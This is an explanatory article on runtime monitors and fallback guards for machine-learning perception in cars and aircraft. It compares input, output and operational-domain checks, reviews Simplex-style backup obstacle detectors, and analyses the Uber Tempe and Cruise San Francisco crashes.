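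*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery overheats uncontrollably. A conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. Engineers can assess the monitor under ISO 26262, while the AI model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. The monitor relieves the AI of safety requirements only if it can intervene in every kind of failure. Skoglund and colleagues also call for checking continuously during use whether the assumptions made in training still hold. SMIRK lacks this clear separation between a conventional monitor and an AI model, because its main monitor is a neural network trained on the same simulated figures as the detector.

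### From simulated shapes to real roads

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits the validity of their negative examples, the images without pedestrians used to train and test the detector. Real recordings naturally include animals, signs and rubbish, but the simulator shows only what someone has scripted, and its scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds. Only about 2% of the development images contained no pedestrian. Most of these were empty. Cylinders appeared in just 0.23% of the development images, but they were essential for the detector to learn to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes.

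The guard's rejection of every shape is weak evidence that it would prevent ghost braking. Cubes and pyramids look very different from people, and the guard might not reject a dog or a coat on a fence post. Real pedestrians also vary much more than eight simulated figures. An autoencoder trained on people with umbrellas, prams and bicycles would have to reconstruct a wider range of images, and it might then also reconstruct many other objects well. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

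Later researchers have mostly reused SMIRK's data. *PCICF* (2025), a system for classifying how pedestrians cross a road, extends SMIRK's 4,928 pedestrian scenarios into a set called MoreSMIRK. The new set includes groups of up to three people because single pedestrians do not represent what a car meets at a city junction. SMIRK's rule that an anomaly stays an anomaly would also need rethinking when several people are in view, because the guard would have to track which person it had rejected. No test of SMIRK's guard in a real car appears to have been published.

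Another simulated study, *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), designs the detector and the OOD check together so that their settings reflect the risk of the whole system. SMIRK's threshold, by contrast, does not account for how much harm each error causes. The co-design study's risk estimate is valid only if the data contain unusual situations in the same proportions as the road does. According to the study, this may be impossible to guarantee with real data, and collecting such situations on real roads can be dangerous. The calculation also assumes that errors in successive images are independent, which is unrealistic, according to the study, because the conditions that make one image unfamiliar usually persist into the next.

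## Comparing input and output checks for camera-guided landing

SMIRK's guard rejected the construction worker because he looked unfamiliar, even though the detector had recognised him. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures how far unfamiliarity and error differ by testing three kinds of monitor on the same neural network. The network finds the runway in images from a landing approach, and a landing system can then calculate the aircraft's position from where the runway appears.

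### Three questions about one image

Before an aircraft relies on the network's answer, engineers may want to know three things:

- Is the aircraft inside its operational design domain (ODD)? An ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and the surrounding conditions with stated limits.
- Does the image resemble the training data? An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor examines the image itself, before the network processes it.
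- Is the network likely to be wrong about this image? An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor examines the network's internal activations or its output.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a model is correct. Researchers have published many activation-based methods as OOD detectors, but Dario and colleagues count them as OMS monitors because an unusual activation can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one.

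The three answers can differ. In light haze, a runway may look unlike anything in the training data, yet the network may still outline it correctly. On a clear day, with the aircraft in the right place, the network may outline a parallel taxiway instead of the runway. If the aircraft approaches from too far to one side, the image may look ordinary and the network may find the runway, but the aircraft is outside the conditions the system was designed for.

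*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, makes the same distinction with road signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers set up the training.

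Whether the network is wrong is the hardest of the three questions to answer because the correct output is unknown during operation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists comparison with another sensor and consistency over time as indirect ways to detect errors, in addition to physical laws and the network's internal state.

### The monitors and the images

The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside a cone-shaped region leading to the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the centreline. Its roll, pitch and yaw must also be within set limits. The full ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the monitor could not check the weather because the data did not record it. In flight, the position would have to come from a source such as satellite navigation, because the monitor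 cannot use the camera-based estimate it is supposed to protect.

The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. This is much simpler than SMIRK's autoencoder, which reconstructs the image. But the OOD monitor doesn't check what the image shows, so a picture of a motorway with ordinary brightness and texture could pass.

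The OMS monitor uses the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. It records these numbers for each correct detection in the training images, sorts them into groups, and stores the range of each number within each group. For example, if one number ranged from 2.1 to 3.4 in a group, a new detection with a value of 4.0 does not fit that group. The monitor rejects detections that fit no group. Leaving out the network's mistakes on the training images keeps the ranges narrow. In tests by Guérin and colleagues, this raised the share of errors that a monitor of this type caught from 75% to 77%, without increasing the share of its alarms that were false.

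The images come from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. Its training set contains 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, of which Dario and colleagues kept only the 64% that lie inside the landing cone. They trained the network on 22 runways and used five others to check it during development. Images of the same runway are so similar that splitting them between the two sets would have made the network look better than it was.

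The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, including some from outside the cone. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one that was not there. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

### Results on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the result. The residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the result. The availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects the result. The table gives these per 1,000 images, and its last column can be calculated from the others.

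| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors accepted (residual hazard) | Correct results rejected (availability cost) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

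The OMS monitor did best on these images. It caught about as many errors as the other two and rejected fewer than half as many correct results. All three together caught nearly half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images on which the network was right.

The error rates among accepted images, in the last column, are less encouraging. Rejecting images at random would leave the rate at 20.2%, and the ODD and OOD monitors barely improve on that. The network was still wrong on 19.5% of the images that passed both of these input checks. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejected another 131 images per 1,000 without lowering the error rate among those accepted.

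Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their individual gains. This is weak evidence, since the gains from monitors that rejected images at random would add up similarly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is not designed to find errors. If the aircraft is outside the landing cone, the monitor should reject the image even if the network is right, but doing so raises its availability cost. The ODD monitor also applies fixed rules to measured quantities, which makes it the easiest of the three to verify and certify.

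### Results on corrupted images

For a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor took no part because the recorded positions stayed the same. Four of the 15 cases show the range of results, again per 1,000 images:

| Corruption | Errors by the network | Caught by OOD | Correct results rejected by OOD | Caught by OMS | Correct results rejected by OMS |
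|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Extreme brightness | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 |
| Heavy noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |

The OOD monitor caught far more errors than the OMS monitor in most cases, but often by rejecting everything. With extreme brightness and heavy noise, it accepted no images. In heavy fog, the network was still correct on about 71% of images, but the OOD monitor rejected 94% of those correct results. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruptions are rare in practice.

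Frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected about the same share of images as it had without corruption. Medium frosted blur apparently changes the four properties the monitor checks too little to trigger it.

The OMS monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors under heavy noise. One likely reason is that it examines only the runways that the network detects, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway altogether. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend using the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the OMS monitor on the rest.

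Dario and colleagues tested one simple example of each kind of monitor on a single network, so their results do not establish which kind is best in general. All the test images were synthetic, and software added the corruptions. If the data had recorded the weather, an ODD monitor could have rejected the foggy images by rule. They also treated each image separately, so the results do not show how often a monitor would interrupt a landing. They judge that each monitor rejects too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system.

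A more specific output check can use the known shape of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. A network locates points such as the runway's corners in the camera image. The system calculates the aircraft position that best fits these points, works out where they should appear from that position, and rejects the result if the mismatch is too large.

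Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves some information for the check. If the network misplaces one corner, the four points may no longer fit any view of the runway. But if all four shift together, they may fit a view from a slightly different position, and the check will miss the error. Valentin and colleagues also have the network estimate its own uncertainty, but they don't rely on this alone, because a network can be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

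### Why most alarms can be false

The runway network was wrong about one image in five. A network fit for use would make far fewer errors, so a larger share of a monitor's alarms would be false. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of the unsafe images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million images, it would catch 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the others. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or fewer than 1 in 100, would be real.

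An aircraft flying at 72 m/s (140 knots) covers the landing cone in about 75 seconds. At ten images per second, this monitor would raise seven or eight false alarms on every approach. If the pilot broke off the landing each time, the aircraft would almost never land. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one safe image in 10,500.

The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends on how common errors are, as well as on the monitor. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, measures this chance, but it has to be calculated from data in which errors are as rare as they will be in operation. It can't be worked out from only recall (the share of errors that the monitor catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct results that it rejects).

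Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct result. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report an AUROC of 0.704 for a monitor that predicts when a car's laser-based detector has missed an object. The monitor flags 76% of the good frames when set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, and 24% when set to catch half of them.

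Hodge and colleagues warn against treating any such score as a measure of safety. Even a monitor that is right 99% of the time can leave serious hazards. They consider missing few OOD inputs more important than a high AUROC, but add that too many false alarms slow the system down. They recommend specifying a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, which developers can test, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They also found that very few papers report a detector's running time, and even fewer consider the worst-case time, which affects whether a guard can meet its deadline.

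### Combining successive images

A guard that receives many images of the same scene can wait for several alarms before it acts, just as the car's monitor waited for three bad readings in a row. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) uses this approach for security cameras, where single-frame alarms were too often false to be useful. Its system confirms an event only if it lasts for several consecutive frames.

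The example above shows how much this can help. Suppose that unsafe conditions last for at least three images and that the monitor's mistakes are independent from one image to the next. Among a million groups of three images, 100 of them unsafe, the results would be:

| The guard acts if the monitor flags | Unsafe groups caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest image | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
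| At least two of the three | 99 | 298 | 25% |
| All three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Requiring alarms on three images in a row nearly eliminates false alarms, because the chance of three false ones in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. But it misses more unsafe conditions, since the monitor has to raise an alarm on all three images. Requiring two out of three catches more unsafe conditions than checking a single image and still removes 97% of the false alarms.

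At ten images per second, waiting for a third alarm takes 0.2 seconds after the first, during which the aircraft flies about 14 m. That delay may be acceptable three miles from the runway, but the car that had a third of a second to spare would lose more than half of that time.

The waiting time doesn't have to be fixed. *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (2026) compares a fixed waiting rule with one based on a model of how long faults last. The model-based rule reacted after an average of 1.6 frames instead of 6.6, but it switched between sensor configurations about 30% more often. Smoothing the fault signal over time improved detection accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. In rain, however, smoothing made brief flickers from droplets look like a lasting fault, which caused more switching.

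As with the stop sign hidden behind a branch, extra images help less when errors persist. The camera looks at the same runway for over a minute during an approach, so an unusual surface or a long shadow can cause the same false alarm in every image. If one in ten of the false alarms in the example had a lasting cause, about 1,000 safe groups per million would trigger three alarms in a row, and the share of alarms that are real under the strictest rule would fall from 99% to 8%.

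A check can also keep missing the same error. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2021 paper on a lightweight monitor, researchers added a constant error to the positions of objects around a car. Checks on each object's history could not detect the error because the history remained consistent. Separate checks against sensor data detected more than 90% of 0.4 m errors at the finest resolution tested.

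The benefit appears small on recorded drives. When Yatbaz and colleagues gave their monitor four frames covering 1.5 seconds instead of one, the false-alarm rate at 95% recall fell only from 82% to 76%. Another version, with eight frames covering 3.5 seconds, reached 77%. The monitor also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones, which the researchers say may be partly because errors persist.

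In a 2021 joint report, the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean restrict the learned component to single images and leave tracking across successive images to conventional software. They consider it good practice to keep the part that is hard to guarantee as small as possible.

### Whether similarity to the training data matters

Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by how well they catch the model's errors, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. To test how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. In most tests, even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images.

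The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a network classified ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles with 94% accuracy. As Guérin and colleagues made the photographs brighter, the accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the images shows when they become out-of-distribution. If engineers set the threshold at the first increase in brightness, the detector would discard four correct answers for every wrong one at that level.

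Some differences from the training data are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar, but it does not make the robot more likely to hit something.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors do not even measure unfamiliarity reliably. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that used the network's internal features scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them. The OOD monitor in the landing study avoids this problem because it does not use the network's features, but it also ignores what the image shows.

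The best reply to these objections is that an OOD check helps keep test evidence valid during operation. EASA and Daedalean point out that any guarantee about a model's performance on new data assumes that the test data and the operational data come from the same source. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) expresses this in a formula, where the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all inputs the model gets wrong. A model's failure rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs it receives.

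For example, suppose a runway network is wrong about 0.1% of clear images and 5% of hazy ones. If 1% of the test images are hazy, the measured error rate is about 0.15%. At an airport where 30% of the images are hazy, the error rate is about 1.6%, about ten times the measured rate. A check that rejected every hazy image would bring the rate among accepted images down to 0.1%, so the test result would again be a safe estimate. It would also reject the 95% of hazy images that the network gets right. That can still be reasonable if the tests included too few hazy images to show how reliable the network is in haze.

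On this view, a mistake on a familiar image is not a failure of the OOD check. Tests should already have shown how common such mistakes are, and engineers can reduce them by improving the network or adding an output check. But nobody has measured the network's error rate on unfamiliar images.

The reply works only if the check detects the differences that affect the network. EASA and Daedalean acknowledge that checking a few properties can show that images differ from the expected ones, but not that they match. In the landing study, images with medium frosted blur passed the OOD monitor as often as ordinary ones, so an engineer relying on the monitor would have expected an error rate of about 20% when the real rate was 39%.

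## Backing up obstacle detection in self-driving cars

In the landing study, the output monitor had nothing to check when the network failed to detect the runway. A self-driving car has the same problem if its network fails to detect a person in the road. Engineers can add a second obstacle detector that is much simpler than the network and can apply the brakes itself. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why a car might need this backup and why detecting an obstacle is not always enough.

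### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when a car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system, and an Uber operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the car's recorded data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian:

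| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
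| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object with no history of movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen this hazard, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

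### Why the car did not brake

When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 m from the woman. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

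The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the one-second delay ended, it would brake to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of the impact. By then it was too late, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h (39 mph).

By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 28 km/h if it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the system detected the emergency. But with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h even without the one-second delay. The late prediction and the gentle braking therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

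The operator was meant to be the main safeguard in an emergency. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and phone records show that her phone was streaming a video. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to react. But it also noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation for failures, especially when it rarely fails. Uber should have treated operator inattention as a likely failure of this safeguard.

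### The guard that Uber had switched off

The Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brake could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

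Volvo simulated how its emergency brake would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of the variations, because slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and the same model of car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

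Uber later moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on priorities for the brakes, and left Volvo's emergency brake on during tests. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake even when this could only make a collision less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. Uber reported that false alarms caused no more hard braking than before, which suggests that the delay had been unnecessary. However, Uber was by then testing at no more than 40 km/h (25 mph), where false alarms may be less of a problem.

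### Why the guard needs its own obstacle detector

Volvo's system could have helped because it had its own radar, camera and software. A guard that checks only steering and braking could not have helped if it had relied on Uber's predictions. If the network misses a lorry ahead, such a guard has no distance to check and approves a command to drive into the lorry.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a valet-parking system whose emergency brake activates when the object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance. A pedestrian the detector misses will therefore not trigger the brake. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose using conditions such as fog and lighting to estimate how reliable the detector is. The car could use this estimate to slow down in fog, but not to locate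 a pedestrian the detector missed.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Sha, 2022) adapts the Simplex architecture to this problem. Ordinary self-driving software drives the car, while a separate safety layer runs a simple obstacle detector on data from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. If the detector finds an obstacle that the driving software has missed and the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

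The second detector can be simple because avoiding a collision requires much less information than driving. The car has to stop for an obstacle whether it is a person, a bicycle or a fallen tree, so the detector doesn't classify it. It needs only the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. Underestimating the distance may cause needless braking but not a collision, so it is more important to limit how far the detector can overestimate it.

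The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers tilted at slightly different angles. On a flat, empty road, each successive beam hits the ground a little farther away, and a line joining neighbouring points has a slope of 0°. On a vertical obstacle, the next point is higher but no farther away, so the slope is 90°. The algorithm marks an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10°.

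This makes it possible to prove when the algorithm will detect an obstacle. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit a vertical obstacle. The slope is 0° on the road, some value θ between the last point on the road and the first on the obstacle, and then 90° on the obstacle. It therefore changes by θ and then by 90° − θ, and at least one of these changes must be 45° or more. This is well above the threshold, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. According to Bansal and colleagues, no such analysis was possible at the time for perception systems based on deep learning.

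The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle farther away must be taller for the algorithm to be certain of detecting it. Bansal and colleagues express this as a straight line:

height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and how it is mounted. If regulations set the smallest obstacle that a car must detect, the line gives the distance D within which detection is certain, less any safety margin. The car must be able to stop within D, which limits its speed to

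v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the deceleration and L is the delay before braking begins. In their simulation, with an obstacle 0.75 m high, this gives a maximum of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h, which corresponds to a D of about 21 m. The other rows in this table apply the same formula to less favourable conditions:

| Conditions | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| As simulated: 7.5 m/s² of braking and a delay of 0.01 s | 64 km/h |
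| Delay of 0.3 s | 56 km/h |
| Slippery road, with 4 m/s² of braking | 47 km/h |
| Haze that cuts the lidar's range from 100 m to 10 m | 44 km/h |

The haze figure uses Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In dense fog, the simulated lidar would have a range of 1 m, but its lowest beam hits the road 3.9 m away. The algorithm needs at least one point on the road, so the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee can also fail with very reflective, transparent or light-absorbing surfaces.

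### Tests of the second detector

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the 93,030 labelled obstacles that were far enough away for the method to apply, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the algorithm had detected a single vehicle but split it into two parts. The researchers concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles that posed a risk of collision.

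This is encouraging, but many of the labels mark the same objects in successive frames, so the test contains far fewer than 7,565 independent cases. The test also did not include bad weather. The proof covers only missed obstacles and sets no limit on false alarms. Needless braking would be a serious hazard here, as SMIRK's designers considered it to be for their system.

The researchers then removed obstacles from the network's output in a driving simulator. They varied the car's initial speed from 5 to 40 m/s and its distance from a vehicle ahead from 10 to 100 m. At or below 17.7 m/s, the results were identical to those of a car that braked from the start. Some collisions were unavoidable even with immediate braking, since a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and some runs began only 10 m from the vehicle ahead. Above 17.7 m/s, the safety layer sometimes detected the obstacle too late, and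 there were more collisions than with braking from the start.

Bansal and colleagues count Tempe among four fatal crashes in which a driving system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. It is not clear that Perception Simplex would have prevented the Tempe crash. The safety layer brakes only for obstacles missing from the network's output. Uber's system was tracking an object the whole time, and its main error was predicting the wrong path. If the network's output had included that object, the safety layer would have left the decision to Uber's software. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the woman was walking into the car's path.

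The design also assumes that data pass between the two layers without loss or delay. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* addresses part of this problem by running neural networks and safety functions on one chip but isolating them. The software that separates them gives each side its own memory and processing resources and limits message delays between them. If the network misses a deadline or an attacker takes over its side, the safety side can still switch to the simple controller. The researchers tried this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

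### Passing information in both directions

Perception Simplex can respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car, and it doesn't use lane markings, so it may stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

In one approach, the safety layer sends the driving software the position of the obstacle it missed and requests a new plan. If the plan passes the safety layer's check, the car follows it, perhaps by changing lanes. If not, the car brakes. This preserves safety if the check is sound, because the car either follows a plan that passed the check or brakes. The new plan also has to arrive while there is still room to brake.

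In the other direction, the network sends the safety layer its estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side. Safety standards normally don't allow a guard to use unverified information in this way. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if the function supplying the information neither depends on obstacle detection nor feeds into it. For example, the safety layer could not use the output of an image-processing step that also supplies the obstacle detector, because a single fault in that step could cause errors in both.

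Synergistic Simplex preserves the guarantee that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle if it stays below the safe speed and only obstacle detection fails. The guarantee no longer holds if lane detection fails too. For example, the network might miss a broken-down lorry and also misplace the lane boundary, so that the lorry appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake for the lorry, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

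Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, since it could drift into oncoming traffic. They compare their assumption that lane detection works with the usual assumption that the brakes do. Unlike brakes, though, lane detection in the system they tested relies on the same neural network and the same camera and lidar data as obstacle detection, so glare could plausibly disrupt both at once. Their definition of independence does not exclude shared inputs.

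In a simulator, they tested the use of lane information, running each design ten times in each situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Result | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | 10 of 10 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions, obstacle in the next lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
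| Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Using lane information reduced stops for an obstacle in the next lane from nine to three, without causing any collisions. In those three runs, the obstacle appeared to encroach slightly on the car's lane. Releasing the throttle added five seconds to completed routes. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither guarded design finished the route, because each run ended when the car stopped.

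The driving network in these tests could not accept a request for a new plan, so the researchers tested the replanning link separately, with different driving software. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The result depended on whether the planner started a lane change before the car came close enough for the safety layer to brake. Nobody has yet tested both links in the same car, and the tests included no traffic or moving pedestrians.

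### Checking the network's output over time

A second detector needs its own algorithm and reliable sensor data. *Taming Silent Failures* presents a less demanding option called FAME, which checks whether the detection network's output stays consistent over time. Engineers write the conditions for consistency in signal temporal logic, and a tool turns them into a small monitoring program. For example, if the network reports a pedestrian within 30 m, its confidence must rise above 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

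The experiment used a similar condition. While a pedestrian is within 30 m in front of the car, the network must detect the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor keeps a running count of recent images that meet the condition, so it needed less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network used.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated drives. Another 100 drives had heavy rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of these, the network broke the condition without any sign of trouble, and the monitor detected 29 of the failures. In one of the detected failures, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

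In the two failures the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The researchers attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. But applying this rule requires knowing what the object really is, which the monitor cannot determine from the network's output. They could check the rule on labeled recordings of drives, but a car on the road would need another source of information, such as a second sensor.

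The Tempe crash shows the same gap. A rule about the system's confidence in its pedestrian detections would not have applied, because the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. A rule against repeated changes of classification could have raised an alarm more than 2.7 seconds before the impact, when the system was alternating between "vehicle" and "unknown". Such a rule is easy to write after the accident, but engineers would have to find out how often harmless objects trigger it.

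The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 drives, but the researchers calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a car that stopped for every alarm would make a needless stop about once every 28 drives. The experiment measured how well the monitor detected failures but did not test whether the car's response to an alarm would be safe.

### When the fallback causes the harm

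On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over. The woman was still trapped underneath, and the taxi dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

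Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions because it gets the car out of the way of traffic. Here, the car had already stopped, and staying stopped would have been safer. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes and, according to Carrier Management (2024), found that the car had failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car hit her, and misjudged its own position. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The car therefore relied on faulty perception to choose its fallback.

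California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise says this was partly because it failed to tell officials, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had dragged the woman. The company halted operations and in November recalled 950 cars to change the software that decided whether to pull over after a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its staff.

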